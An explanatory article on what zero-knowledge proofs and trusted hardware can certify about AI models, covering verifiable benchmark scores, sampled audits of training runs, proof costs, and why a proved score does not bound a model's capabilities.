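# Why cryptographic proofs can certify an AI model's test scores but not the limits of its capabilities

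## What would it mean to check a model's capabilities with a cryptographic proof?

A large language model, the kind of AI model behind today's chatbots, is mathematically a very long formula containing billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the formula gives useful outputs. After that, they stay fixed and determine how the model responds to any input. Running an input through the formula once is called a forward pass. Each pass produces roughly one piece of a word, so a long answer takes many passes. Many companies keep their weights secret because anyone with a copy can run the model.

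A zero-knowledge proof lets someone who holds secret data convince someone else that a statement about the data is true without revealing anything else. The UN's *Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) gives the example "I am an adult at least 21 years old". The listener should learn that this is true, but not the speaker's birth date. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced such proofs in the 1980s. Some researchers now want to apply them to AI models. This raises the question of whether a proof can cover only a model's answer to one input, or also its result on a whole test, or even the limits of what it can do.

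### One output from hidden weights

A network with six weights is enough to show the mechanism. It takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and returns one number, $y$:

$$h_1 = \max(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2,\ 0), \qquad h_2 = \max(w_3x_1 + w_4x_2,\ 0), \qquad y = w_5h_1 + w_6h_2$$

Suppose the developer's secret weights are 2, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 4. On the input (3, 1), the two sums are 5 and −2. The second becomes 0, so the output is 1·5 + 4·0 = 5. The developer wants to convince an outsider that the output is 5 without showing the weights.

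The developer starts by publishing a commitment to the model's weights. To make it, the developer runs the weights and a long random number through a hash function, a standard routine that turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Nobody can in practice find a second set of weights with the same fingerprint, so the developer cannot swap the model later without being noticed. The random number matters here because the model has only six weights, all small whole numbers, and an outsider could otherwise find them by trying every combination until the fingerprints matched.

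The next piece is the circuit, a fixed list of arithmetic constraints that hold only if the computation is correct. Here it contains $a_1 = 3w_1 + w_2$, the corresponding equation for $a_2$, and the equation for $y$. The max step becomes three constraints, $h \ge 0$, $h \ge a$ and $h(h - a) = 0$, because $h = \max(a, 0)$ is the only number that satisfies all three. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) explains its proposal with a two-layer network of this shape, but handles the max step with a lookup table. Another constraint requires the weights in the computation to hash to the published fingerprint. Without it, the developer could use any six numbers that give 5.

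The developer's software then fills in the secret values and produces a proof, a short string that the outsider checks against the fingerprint, the input (3, 1) and the output 5. An honest developer always passes this check, while a cheating one passes with only negligible probability, a property called soundness. The proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond the claim. In many modern systems, checking it takes far less work than redoing the computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) divides public from secret information in the same way for a language model. The architecture, test sequences, commitment and claimed value are public, while the weights and all intermediate results stay private. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) uses the term "verifiable inference" for proofs that a committed model produced a given output on a given input. Generating these proofs takes much more computation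 than the forward pass.

The outsider has learned only that the committed weights give 5 on the input (3, 1). The same weights give 8 on (1, 3), but the proof doesn't show this. A developer whose sixth weight was 0 instead of 4 would also have proved a 5 on (3, 1), and that network gives 0 on (1, 3). The two networks have different fingerprints, but an outsider cannot tell from a fingerprint which network it came from. To find out, the outsider needs another proof on a different input, such as (1, 3).

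Many such proofs can be combined to certify a test score. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) run a private model on a labelled dataset and prove that it produced each output. They can then prove that the average score was calculated correctly from those outputs, and they publish the result with the fingerprint of the weights. A customer who later uses the model can demand proof that an answer came from weights with the same fingerprint, which makes it hard for a company to advertise one model and serve a cheaper one.

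### Why regulators and rival states want such proofs

Outsiders currently have to rely mostly on what a developer says about its model. South and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider can invent a model's test outputs or its average score, and that some models that affect people's lives, such as those that screen job applicants, have no public interface that would let anyone test them. Regulators are not much better placed. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk at about 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) of training compute, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that enforcement depends on what developers report about themselves.

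The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, says that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. The brief lists "evaluation results assessing a system's capabilities and propensities" among the claims that verification might cover, and calls for checking them without exposing the system or its owner's trade secrets.

The need is greater between rival states, since neither side will hand over its models. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) observes that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether each state can tell if the others comply. An article in Lawfare describes how the United States and China might check compliance under an AI treaty. One side would run agreed code on its private data, and the other would get the result with assurance that the right code ran on the right data.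 Arms control offers a hardware precedent. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe and colleagues (2016) used neutrons to test whether two objects match without recording data about either, so an inspector could in principle confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) defines the problem as one between a model owner and an outside evaluator, each with information to protect that the other may need. The evaluator's might be the test questions, which a developer could otherwise use for training. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats zero-knowledge proofs as a "plan B" in case they mature, and proposes instead that inspectors examine the evidence in rooms cut off from any network.

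### Capability, score and propensity

"Capability" needs a definition before anyone can ask whether a proof reaches it. Let $M$ be a model and $T$ a class of tasks, together with a measure $s$ of how well an attempt at a task succeeds. Let $e$ stand for an elicitation procedure, which means everything someone does to bring out the model's best performance: prompts, tools, repeated attempts, further training. Write $M_e$ for the model equipped in that way. Then the capability of $M$ on $T$ within a budget $B$ is

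$$C(M, T, B) = \max_{e\,:\,\mathrm{cost}(e) \le B} \ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\,s(t, M_e(t))\,\big]$$

In words, $C$ is the highest expected score that the model reaches on tasks drawn from $T$, over all procedures that cost at most $B$. The definition needs a budget because further training counts as elicitation. With unlimited money, one could retrain a weak model into a strong one, and $C$ would then reflect the money spent rather than the model.

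A score comes from a single test. It fixes a task set $t_1, \dots, t_n$, a scoring rule $r$ and a procedure $e_0$:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(t_i, M_{e_0}(t_i))$$

If the tasks are a fair sample from $T$, the rule $r$ agrees with $s$, and $e_0$ stays within the budget $B$, then the expected value of $S$ is at most $C(M, T, B)$, because $C$ is a maximum over procedures that include $e_0$. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 programming tasks from a plain prompt and 55 once it can run its own code. A developer could prove that both scores are correct. They are evidence that the capability is about 0.55 or more, but they don't establish an upper limit. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) describes this asymmetry, noting that evaluators readily show that a model can do something but rarely give rigorous evidence that it cannot.

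Propensity is a separate quantity that measures how often a model does something under ordinary conditions. It is an average over the situations that arise in use, and it involves no search for the best procedure. A model that could write working malware but refuses nearly every request for it has high capability and low propensity. A proof that it refused 1,000 requests would provide some evidence about its propensity but very little about its capability.

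### The argument

With these definitions, the case against certifying the limits of a model's capabilities runs as follows.

1. A cryptographic proof certifies the result of a fixed computation on committed data, such as a model's score on a given benchmark.
2. The score depends on the benchmark. Its tasks and scoring rule stand in for the dangerous activity, and a correct computation does not show that they are a good substitute.
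3. Capabilities can emerge, in the sense that larger models show abilities that the performance of smaller ones did not lead observers to expect. Facts about a training run that a proof can certify, such as its compute, therefore do not settle what the finished model can do.
4. Capability is a maximum over elicitation procedures. Any test tries a few of them, and someone may later find a better one.
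5. So a proof can certify a model's scores, but it cannot certify that $C(M, T, B)$ lies below the level at which the model becomes dangerous.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) explains that a model's failure on a benchmark is reassuring only if we assume that success on the benchmark is necessary for success at the dangerous task. That assumption is wrong if the model can do the task in an unanticipated way that doesn't require the tested skill. For instance, a model might fail to write a piece of attack software from scratch but still be able to adapt one that somebody has published.

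*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a follow-up by the same authors, makes a similar claim, that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities. The paper does not discuss cryptography, but its claim extends easily to proofs, because attaching a proof to an evaluation removes the worry that the developer misreported the result without fixing any of the evaluation's other weaknesses.

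Advocates of proofs do not necessarily dispute this. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues limit their main claim to proving whether a developer carried out the declared training procedure. They also allow for proofs of benchmark performance, but only after training, because nobody can know that performance at the start.

A model's weights determine its response to every input (in a language model, the probability of every possible next word piece), so the looser claim that capabilities are "not encoded in the parameters" is wrong as it stands. Sometimes a short computation on the weights even proves an upper limit on the output. The earlier six-weight network has such a limit when both inputs lie between 0 and 3. Since $w_5$ and $w_6$ are positive, the output is a convex function of the input, and a convex function on a square reaches its maximum at a corner. The outputs at the four corners are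 0, 6, 12 and 3, so no input in the range can produce an output above 12. A circuit can prove this absence by checking two signs and four forward passes, and it reveals nothing about the weights except the bound and those signs.

Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for a large language model and a property like "gives effective help with an attack". The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that techniques for interpreting a model's inner workings are currently inadequate for verifying them to other parties. Trying every input is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 pieces. No known short computation on the weights yields $C$, though a future discovery could change that.

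$C$ also depends on more than the weights. The equipped model $M_e$ may include a search engine, a code interpreter, other models or a human collaborator, and a commitment to the weights covers none of these. A developer can commit to the software as well, but a person's judgement, a laboratory experiment or a live web page cannot be written as a list of arithmetic constraints. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, study computations that consult such outside sources. Working in a standard idealised model of hash functions, they show that some of these computations have no zero-knowledge proof, even if both parties may compute for much longer than the original computation took. They also show that if the outside source attaches a cryptographic signature to each answer, every such computation has an efficient zero-knowledge proof. A panel of biologists could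 thus sign its grades for a model's laboratory advice, and a developer could prove a score based on them without publishing the advice. The signatures would show that the grades came from the panel, but not that the panel graded well or asked the model the right questions.

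## What can a proof about a model establish today?

Researchers have built systems that prove the benchmark results of small models. They have also proposed, but not yet built, a system that would prove facts about how a developer trained a large model. In both cases, what a proof establishes depends on what goes into the computation it covers.

### A proved benchmark result, step by step

South and colleagues use a small network that recognizes handwritten digits as one of their examples. The developer converts the trained network into a standard file format, and a program compiles the file into a circuit. The circuit works on whole numbers, so the compiler rounds the weights and intermediate results, which can shift an output by a few per cent. The developer can measure the rounded network's accuracy before generating any proofs. Compiling also produces a large key for generating proofs,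 which the developer keeps, and a small key for checking them, which the developer publishes.

Next, the developer runs the network on every test image in the ordinary way and records the answers. For each image, the proving software generates a proof that weights with the published fingerprint produce the recorded answer. Proving is slower than running the test, but the developer can finish the test first and generate the proofs later, on many machines at once.

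What remains is to add up the score. The simple way is to publish all the proofs in a bundle with the correct answers, so that anyone can check each proof and count. For the digit test the bundle comes to less than 100 MB. It exposes every output, though, and a competitor could train a copy of the model on them. To avoid this, the developer can build another circuit that takes the outputs as secret input. The circuit checks that every proof is valid and carries the same fingerprint, compares each output with the correct answer, and reveals only the total. For $N$ images $x_i$ with correct digits $y_i$, a proof of 97% accuracy then establishes this statement about the public fingerprint $h$:

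$$\text{there are weights } W \text{ such that } \ \mathrm{hash}(W) = h \ \text{ and } \ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i, W) = y_i\big] = 0.97$$

Here $f$ is the network, and the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Hiding the outputs requires extra computation and also makes it harder for outsiders to discover problems the benchmark wasn't designed to measure. South and colleagues point out that an outsider who can see the outputs may find such problems. For example, a face-recognition system with good overall accuracy might turn out to work much better on white and male faces. Similarly, an evaluator who reads a model's answers to a capability test may notice that it solved the problems but lost marks for bad formatting, which could not be inferred from a score of 12% alone.

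Language models make the work harder because South and colleagues' method needs a separate proof for each token (word piece) of an answer. A multiple-choice question needs only one proof, while a a programming task in HumanEval needs many because the answer is a whole program. HumanEval grades that program by running it. With an open bundle, the inspector can run the code. If the developer wants to hide the code and still prove that it passes, the circuit must check that the tokens are in the right order and also verify the program's execution, which South and colleagues describe as much harder.

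The certificate guarantees little if the test is bad. A developer could train a model to do well only on the benchmark, then serve customers that same model, and it would pass every check.

### Making a model's answers repeatable

A proof needs one definite computation, but running a language model normally involves randomness. The model computes a probability for every possible next word piece, and the software around it picks one at random. A committed seed removes this randomness. The seed is a starting number for a generator that produces a long random-looking sequence, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Once the seed is fixed, the weights and the prompt determine the whole answer.

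The developer shouldn't choose the seed alone. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks, its score will usually land within about 10 points of 50. A developer who privately tries 1,000 seeds can expect the lowest score to be around 34, and could then publish a valid proof of that score. To prevent this, the developer should commit to the weights before the evaluator picks the seed.

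Rounding is a subtler problem. GPUs, the chips that run AI models, store numbers with limited precision. A common 32-bit format cannot represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. A GPU may add thousands of numbers in whatever order its parallel parts finish, so two runs of the same model on the same prompt can differ slightly. If two candidate words are nearly tied, that difference can change the answer.

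The circuits of South and colleagues avoid the problem by using whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same sum in any order. But the score they prove is for a rounded copy of the model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues force the additions into a fixed order so that their proof can cover the arithmetic the GPUs actually performed. When they trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs, this made each step take between 1.6% and 8.2% longer. The slowdown grew with the length of the text that the model processed at once.

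### Proving how a developer trained a model

A benchmark proof starts from finished weights and doesn't show how they were produced. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues addresses pre-training, the long phase in which a model learns from a very large body of text. In each of the many steps of pre-training, the software runs the model on a batch of text, works out how each weight should change to improve the model's predictions, and updates the weights. They cite an earlier estimate that proving a training run takes about 500,000 times the resources of the training itself, and propose checking a random sample of the steps instead.

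Before training, the developer commits to the initial weights, the dataset and a specification of one complete training step. The commitments to the data and weights use a Merkle tree. Software hashes each small piece of the data, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. The developer can later reveal one piece and show that it belongs to the tree by supplying only the hashes along its path to the top, about 30 for a billion pieces.

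At every training step, the developer's machines compute such fingerprints for six tables of intermediate results in each layer of the network. The developer publishes the fingerprints in a chain where each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can later change an entry without invalidating every entry after it.

All of this still comes from the developer, who could publish consistent fingerprints for an imaginary run while the real machines did something else. The design therefore has the auditor attach a passive listening device to the network cables between the machines. The device fingerprints the traffic, and the developer's record has to match those fingerprints. The device cannot detect traffic between chips inside one machine, and the design does not close this gap.

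The auditor also picks a secret random seed before training and publishes a commitment to it. When the record is complete, the auditor signs it and reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and individual numbers to check. The developer reruns the selected steps from stored weights and proves that the selected numbers follow from the specification. If the developer knew the seed in advance, they could confine any cheating to steps that nobody would check.

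How much assurance this gives depends on how widely the cheating is spread. Suppose that 1% of the steps are corrupt and the auditor samples 1,000. Each sample misses with probability 0.99, so the chance of missing every corrupt step is

$$(1 - 0.01)^{1000} \approx 4.3 \times 10^{-5}$$

or about 4.3 in 100,000. This assumes that the check on a sampled step finds whatever is wrong with it. If only 0.1% of the steps are corrupt, the same sample misses them all 37% of the time. A single corrupt step in a run of 100,000 escapes with probability 99%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this and call the design "detection-grade", meaning that it catches cheating on a large scale.

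One estimate puts the cost of fully checking a single training step of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, at about $14,000. A thousand such checks would cost $14 million, compared with an estimated $100 million for the training run itself. The audit proposed with these estimates would cost about $326,000 and include only ten full checks, along with thousands of narrower ones that each cover one operation or a few layers. If 1% of the training steps were corrupt, ten full checks alone would miss all of them about 90% of the time. The narrower checks improve the chance of detection most when the cheating affects many operations in each corrupt step.

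Honest runs will also contain errors, because chips occasionally miscalculate without warning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect about 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of this size. A flipped digit looks the same whether a fault or a person caused it, and they list telling the two apart as an unsolved problem.

### Claims about the run and claims about the finished model

The same machinery can enforce limits that the developer announces before training. For a limit on compute, each step's proof carries a running total:

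$$F(t) = F(t-1) + F_{\text{step}}(t), \qquad F(t) \le F_{\max}$$

The committed specification determines $F_{\text{step}}(t)$, the number of operations in step $t$. If the limit is 10²⁵ operations and each step takes 10²⁰, the total reaches the limit after 100,000 steps, and the developer cannot produce a valid proof for the next step.

The counter covers only one training run. If a developer kept training the finished weights on other machines with no listening device attached, the counter would not include that extra training. But the extra training would change the weights' fingerprint, so the evasion would fail once someone asked for proofs tied to the original fingerprint.

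Besides claims about compute, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list two kinds of claim that a developer could fix before training. A claim about procedure might be that the run contains no reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good outputs. A claim about data content might be that a public classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, would flag less than a stated fraction of the dataset.

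These claims differ greatly in how easily an auditor can catch a false one. Understating compute leaves obvious traces. If the real model is wider than declared, its table of weights has the wrong shape, and the first request to reveal a weight fails. Extra layers produce intermediate results that don't match the record, and extra steps produce extra network traffic that the auditor can count. If the developer uses $\alpha$ times the declared data, $Q$ random checks catch it with probability $1 - \alpha^{-Q}$, so seven checks catch a doubled dataset 99% of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute claim would cost $15,000 to $25,000, compared with $7 million to $14 million for 500 to 1,000 full checks of random steps.

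A proof can give only limited evidence about what a training dataset contains. An auditor can draw 1,000 random texts from the committed dataset and have the proof circuit run a classifier for unwanted material on each. If it flags none, the fraction of the dataset it would flag is probably below 0.3%. But a developer might phrase the unwanted material so that the classifier doesn't recognise it, and the data would still match its cryptographic fingerprints. The amount of computation that went into a model is the easiest thing to certify, though whether it predicts the model's abilities is a separate question. Certification gets harder as the claim comes closer to what the model may have learned.

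Claims about the finished model need a proof that runs once, on the final weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give two examples, the overall size of the weights and "benchmark performance under a public evaluator". They call both properties emergent, meaning only that their values are unknown at the start. This doesn't prevent a proof, since the overall size of the weights, for instance, is a simple sum over numbers that the developer has already committed to. The benchmark example is harder because someone has to supply the public evaluator, a program that includes the tasks, the prompts and the grading, and the proposal doesn't discuss what it should contain.

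A regulator might also want to know that the tested model is the one that came out of the audited training run. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, divide a model's life into six stages, including evaluation, that run from collecting data to deleting some of it from a trained model. They found proof methods for individual stages but no working system that joined all of them. Two stages can be joined only if the fingerprint of the first stage's output matches the fingerprint of the next stage's input. The two systems described here could not be joined as they stand, because the training design fingerprints the weights in the GPU's own number format and the benchmark circuit fingerprints a rounded copy. A further proof would have to link the two fingerprints.

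A bigger gap is that the design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, which developers usually use to train a model further after pre-training. It also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, in which each word piece passes through only a small part of the network. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that both are increasingly important to what the most advanced models can do.

### What proofs cost

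ZKML and zkLLM, both from 2024, were early systems for proving a language model's output. VeriLoRA (2026) proves steps of fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model a little further. The figures for these three come from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' survey of earlier work.

| System | What the proof covers | Parameters | Time to generate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | one output of GPT-2 | 81 million | about 1 hour |
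| zkLLM (2024) | one forward pass | 13 billion | under 15 minutes |
| South and colleagues (2024) | one word piece from a toy language model | 250,000 | 46 minutes |
| Wang (2025) | one component of DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion (whole model) | 5.4 hours |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | one small fine-tuning step | 13 billion | about 4 minutes |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) | one sampled pre-training step | 405 billion | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs (estimate) |

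The rows' results come from very different hardware, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Parameter count can also be a poor guide to the work of proving, which depends on the number of operations. In tests by South and colleagues, an image generator with about a million parameters needed 142 seconds per proof, while the toy language model, a quarter of its size, needed 2,781 seconds and a proving key of 219 GB. Checking the language model's proof took under 3 seconds.

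The largest model attempted is DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public, in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025). Wang converted the model to whole-number arithmetic, which increased its size from 680 GB to 2.5 TB. The software proves small parts of the model separately, then merges the proofs into a single short one. Wang timed individual components on one workstation rather than a complete answer. The step that turns words into numbers took 4,823 seconds. One of the steps that encode word order took 19,275 seconds, and every layer of the model needs that step. These timings make even a short test of the whole model look impractical on similar hardware, although the final proof is quick to check and Wang presents the framework as efficient.

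At zkLLM's speed, proving the results of a test with 1,000 multiple-choice questions would take roughly 250 hours on one machine, or two and a half hours on a hundred, which is affordable. A long programming task in which the model writes 100,000 word pieces would take roughly 25,000 machine-hours if each piece needed its own proof. A better circuit could reduce this a great deal, since a language model can process a finished text in one pass and compute its prediction for every position. However, the most advanced models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and long tasks often matter most for dangerous capabilities.

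Sampling would help here as it does in training. The developer could commit to all the answers on a large test and then prove only those that the evaluator picks at random. If the developer had falsified 5% of the answers, 100 random checks would have about a 0.6% chance of missing all of them.

The overhead figures for the training design are estimates, apart from some measurements of its effect on training speed. The estimates assume that each GPU can prove a million constraints per second. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a full training step, in the GPU's own arithmetic, for a language model with even a million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call producing such a proof the riskiest part of their plan and say that a fundamental obstacle to it would force a redesign. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years.

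### Trusted hardware as an alternative

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. To run a private test, the developer and the evaluator first approve the test program. The developer then loads encrypted weights, and the evaluator loads encrypted questions. The chip runs the program and signs a statement containing the score and the fingerprints of everything that went in. It signs with its own key, which the manufacturer vouches for.

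The processor simply runs the program, so the test can run at near-normal speed. The model keeps its usual number format, and the program can include code execution and other tools. For a long test of a large model, this approach looks much more practical today than a zero-knowledge proof.

The disadvantage is that everyone has to trust the chip. Wang lists limited memory, reliance on proprietary hardware and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as a chip's timing or power use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that only a few companies make suitable chips, which is a serious problem for an agreement between rival states. They estimate that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

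Proofs still require some trust. The system that South and colleagues use depends on public starting values that many people generate together. Anyone who knew all the secret numbers behind those values could forge proofs, so the system is secure only if at least one participant destroyed their share. Wang's system doesn't need this setup. The training design depends on a physical device in the developer's data centre, which somebody has to build, install and protect from tampering.

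The chip's signed statement and the zero-knowledge proof make the same claim, that this program, run on this data, gave this result. Better hardware or proofs that need less computation would make that claim easier to certify or believe, but would not change what it covers.

### A benchmark run is itself a computation

A good objection to the view that proofs cannot certify capability is that a benchmark run is a computation like any other, so a circuit can include even the parts that seem too imprecise for it. Random sampling becomes deterministic once the parties fix a seed. If a second AI model grades the answers, its developer can commit to its weights, and the circuit can include its computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan to handle reinforcement learning this way, with committed seeds for the model's outputs and a committed rule or model for the rewards.

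The objection extends to elicitation. A scaffold is a program, and some proof systems can already prove that an ordinary program was executed correctly. Outside sources that the model consults can sign their answers, as in the work of Chiesa and colleagues. A proof can even cover further training, since VeriLoRA proves steps of it. A developer could therefore prove that a model scored 20% on a set of attack-planning tasks after a specified round of fine-tuning, with specified tools and the best of 10,000 specified prompts. The only barrier is the cost of producing such a proof, which is falling.

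All of this is correct. It defeats the claim that nobody can prove anything about capability because capability shows itself only in behaviour. It doesn't deliver an upper limit, because the circuit needs the tasks, the scoring rule and the elicitation procedures as inputs. If $E$ is the list of procedures that the parties wrote down, the proof establishes that

$$\max_{e \in E} S_e = 0.20$$

where $S_e$ is the score with procedure $e$. The capability $C(M, T, B)$ also takes in affordable procedures that are missing from the list, such as prompts that nobody has thought of or training on data that nobody has collected. A longer list brings the two closer together, but the proof contains no information about how close they are. Nor does it show that the tasks and the scoring rule were well chosen.

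An inspector with full access to the weights also has to choose tasks and prompts, so the difficulty isn't unique to cryptography. But the inspector can read a failed attempt, work out what went wrong and try something else. An evaluator who receives a single certificate that reveals only a score can't do this. Proofs would allow it if the developer agreed to run new tests on request and reveal the answers, but the developer would then have to generate new proofs each time and give up some of the secrecy that made proofs attractive.

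## How much does the choice of benchmark change the answer?

A proof of a test score covers one list of questions, but the people who ask for the proof usually care about questions that aren't on the list. For instance, a hospital that buys a diagnostic model wants correct answers for next year's patients, but the certificate only covers old cases. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) shows that a dishonest developer can exploit this difference without breaking any cryptography.

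### The test set and the cases it stands for

Their main example is an insurance company whose private model approves or denies claims. The auditor wants an accurate model, but the company saves money each time the model denies a claim. In the schemes that Luck and colleagues criticize, the auditor sends the company a set $S$ of $n$ claims $x$ with their correct decisions $y$. The company then commits to a model $h$ and proves that the model's error rate on $S$ is no higher than an agreed limit $t$:

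$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbf{1}\big[h(x)\neq y\big]\ \le\ t$$

What the auditor actually wants is for the same limit to hold for claims that the company has yet to receive. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of claims, meaning all the claims that might come in, together with how likely each one is. The auditor's goal is then

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[h(x)\neq y\big]\ \le\ t$$

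A valid proof establishes the first inequality but not the second. The company saw $S$ before it committed to a model, so it could pick one that does well on $S$ but badly elsewhere.

Luck and colleagues built such models from standard datasets on subjects like employment, credit and crime. One model passed its audit with over 99% accuracy but got less than 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution, which is worse than guessing on yes-or-no decisions. In the fairness tests, the difference between men's and women's rates of positive decisions was close to 0 on the audit data and close to 1, the largest possible value, on new data. The proofs were sound, and an extra proof that the company had trained its model correctly would not have exposed the problem. Common statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data regularly did not reveal it either.

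Most of these experiments used decision trees, which classify a case by asking a series of questions and are far simpler than language models. Luck and colleagues report only preliminary results for neural networks, so the drop from 99% to 30% shows that the loophole exists but doesn't predict how large it would be in a chatbot. They also examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. This finding is conditional for three of the six, whose papers suggest using public test data but don't fully specify the procedure. The remaining three of the nine resist the attack, but they too certify results only for the data used.

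A developer that wants to hide a dangerous capability could exploit the same gap to get a low score instead of a high one. It would need a model that fails the benchmark's tasks but succeeds at others of the same kind.

### Committing first and drawing the test afterwards

The remedy is to change the order. The developer first publishes the commitment to the model. The auditor then draws test cases at random from $\mathcal{D}$ and sends them to the developer, who proves the score on them as before. The developer can no longer fit the model to the test, because the model was fixed before the cases were drawn.

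The auditor can also calculate how far the score might be from the truth. Let $\mu$ be the model's true average score on $\mathcal{D}$ and $\hat\mu$ its score on $n$ independent draws, with each task marked between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance of an error of $\delta$ or more:

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat\mu-\mu|\ge\delta\,\big]\ \le\ 2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

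Suppose the auditor wants to be within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The right-hand side must then be at most 0.05 with $\delta = 0.05$, which gives

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 0.05^2}\ =\ \frac{3.689}{0.005}\ \approx\ 737.8$$

So 738 fresh tasks are enough, whether the model is a decision tree or the largest language model, and no matter how many tasks $\mathcal{D}$ contains. Reducing the error to at most 1 point takes 18,445 tasks.

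Luck and colleagues build this margin into the pass mark. The auditor accepts a measured error rate up to $t+\delta$ and can then conclude that the true rate is at most $t+2\delta$. With 738 tasks, a limit of 10% and a margin of 5 points, the auditor would pass any model that measured 15% or less. A model with a true error rate of 10% or less would pass at least 95% of the time, and one with a true rate above 20% would fail at least 95% of the time. For stricter guarantees, Luck and colleagues suggest 10,000 samples with a margin of 2 points or 40,000 with a margin of 1 point, either of which brings the chance of a wrong verdict below one in a thousand.

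This holds only if the tasks are drawn independently. If an evaluator makes 738 tasks by changing the names and numbers in ten templates, the test may be little more informative than one with ten tasks. The tasks are also hard to reuse, because a developer that runs its own model on them sees them. Luck and colleagues conclude that a scheme which reuses test data the developer has largely learned is unlikely to be secure. Every new version of a model has a new fingerprint, so it needs a new test. If a specialist took four hours to write and check each task, 738 tasks would take about a year and a half of full-time work, which helps explain why evaluators prefer to reuse a public benchmark.

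### Which tasks to draw from

The remedy assumes that everyone knows what $\mathcal{D}$ is. An insurer can sample from real claims, but there is no comparable stream of attempts to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, so evaluators have to invent the tasks and decide how common each kind should be. Different choices give different values of $\mu$ for the same model. If a model solves 60% of tasks that involve adapting existing attack software and 10% of tasks that involve writing it from scratch, its score could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, depending on the mix of the two.

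Drawing tasks at random from a public collection doesn't avoid the problem either. A developer could train its model on the whole collection before committing to the model. The model would then do well on any sample, and the auditor would correctly conclude that it does well on the collection. That result may reveal little about how well the model does on similar tasks outside the collection. The auditor needs a collection that is secret, or one too large and varied for a model to learn task by task.

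Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, work out what a tester can conclude when there are several distributions, which they call environments. If the environments have nothing in common, a good result in one is no evidence about the others, and the number of tests must grow roughly in proportion to the number of environments. For 20 unrelated kinds of dangerous activity, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 1,337 tasks for each kind, or 26,740 in total, is enough to estimate all 20 scores to within 5 points at once with 95% confidence.

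Overlap between environments reduces the cost. The tester can draw tasks from a single shared distribution $q$ and give each result more or less weight depending on how common that task is in the environment of interest. Wu and colleagues measure how well one shared distribution can stand in for environments $p_1,\dots,p_m$ with the quantity

$$V=\min_{q}\ \max_{i}\ \sum_{z}\frac{\big(p_i(z)-q(z)\big)^2}{q(z)}$$

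where $z$ runs over the tasks. They show that a number of tests proportional to $(1+V)\log(m/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ is enough, where $\varepsilon$ is now the permitted error and $\delta$ the permitted chance of exceeding it. For example, if every environment draws evenly from some half of the same pool of tasks, a $q$ that draws evenly from the whole pool gives $V\le 1$. The tester can then cover a hundred such environments with far fewer than a hundred times the tests that one would need.

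These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to certify average performance. But Wu and colleagues assume that the tester knows all the environments in advance, and they leave partly specified sets to later work. Tests for dangerous capabilities usually involve a partly specified set, because nobody can list every way someone might misuse a model.

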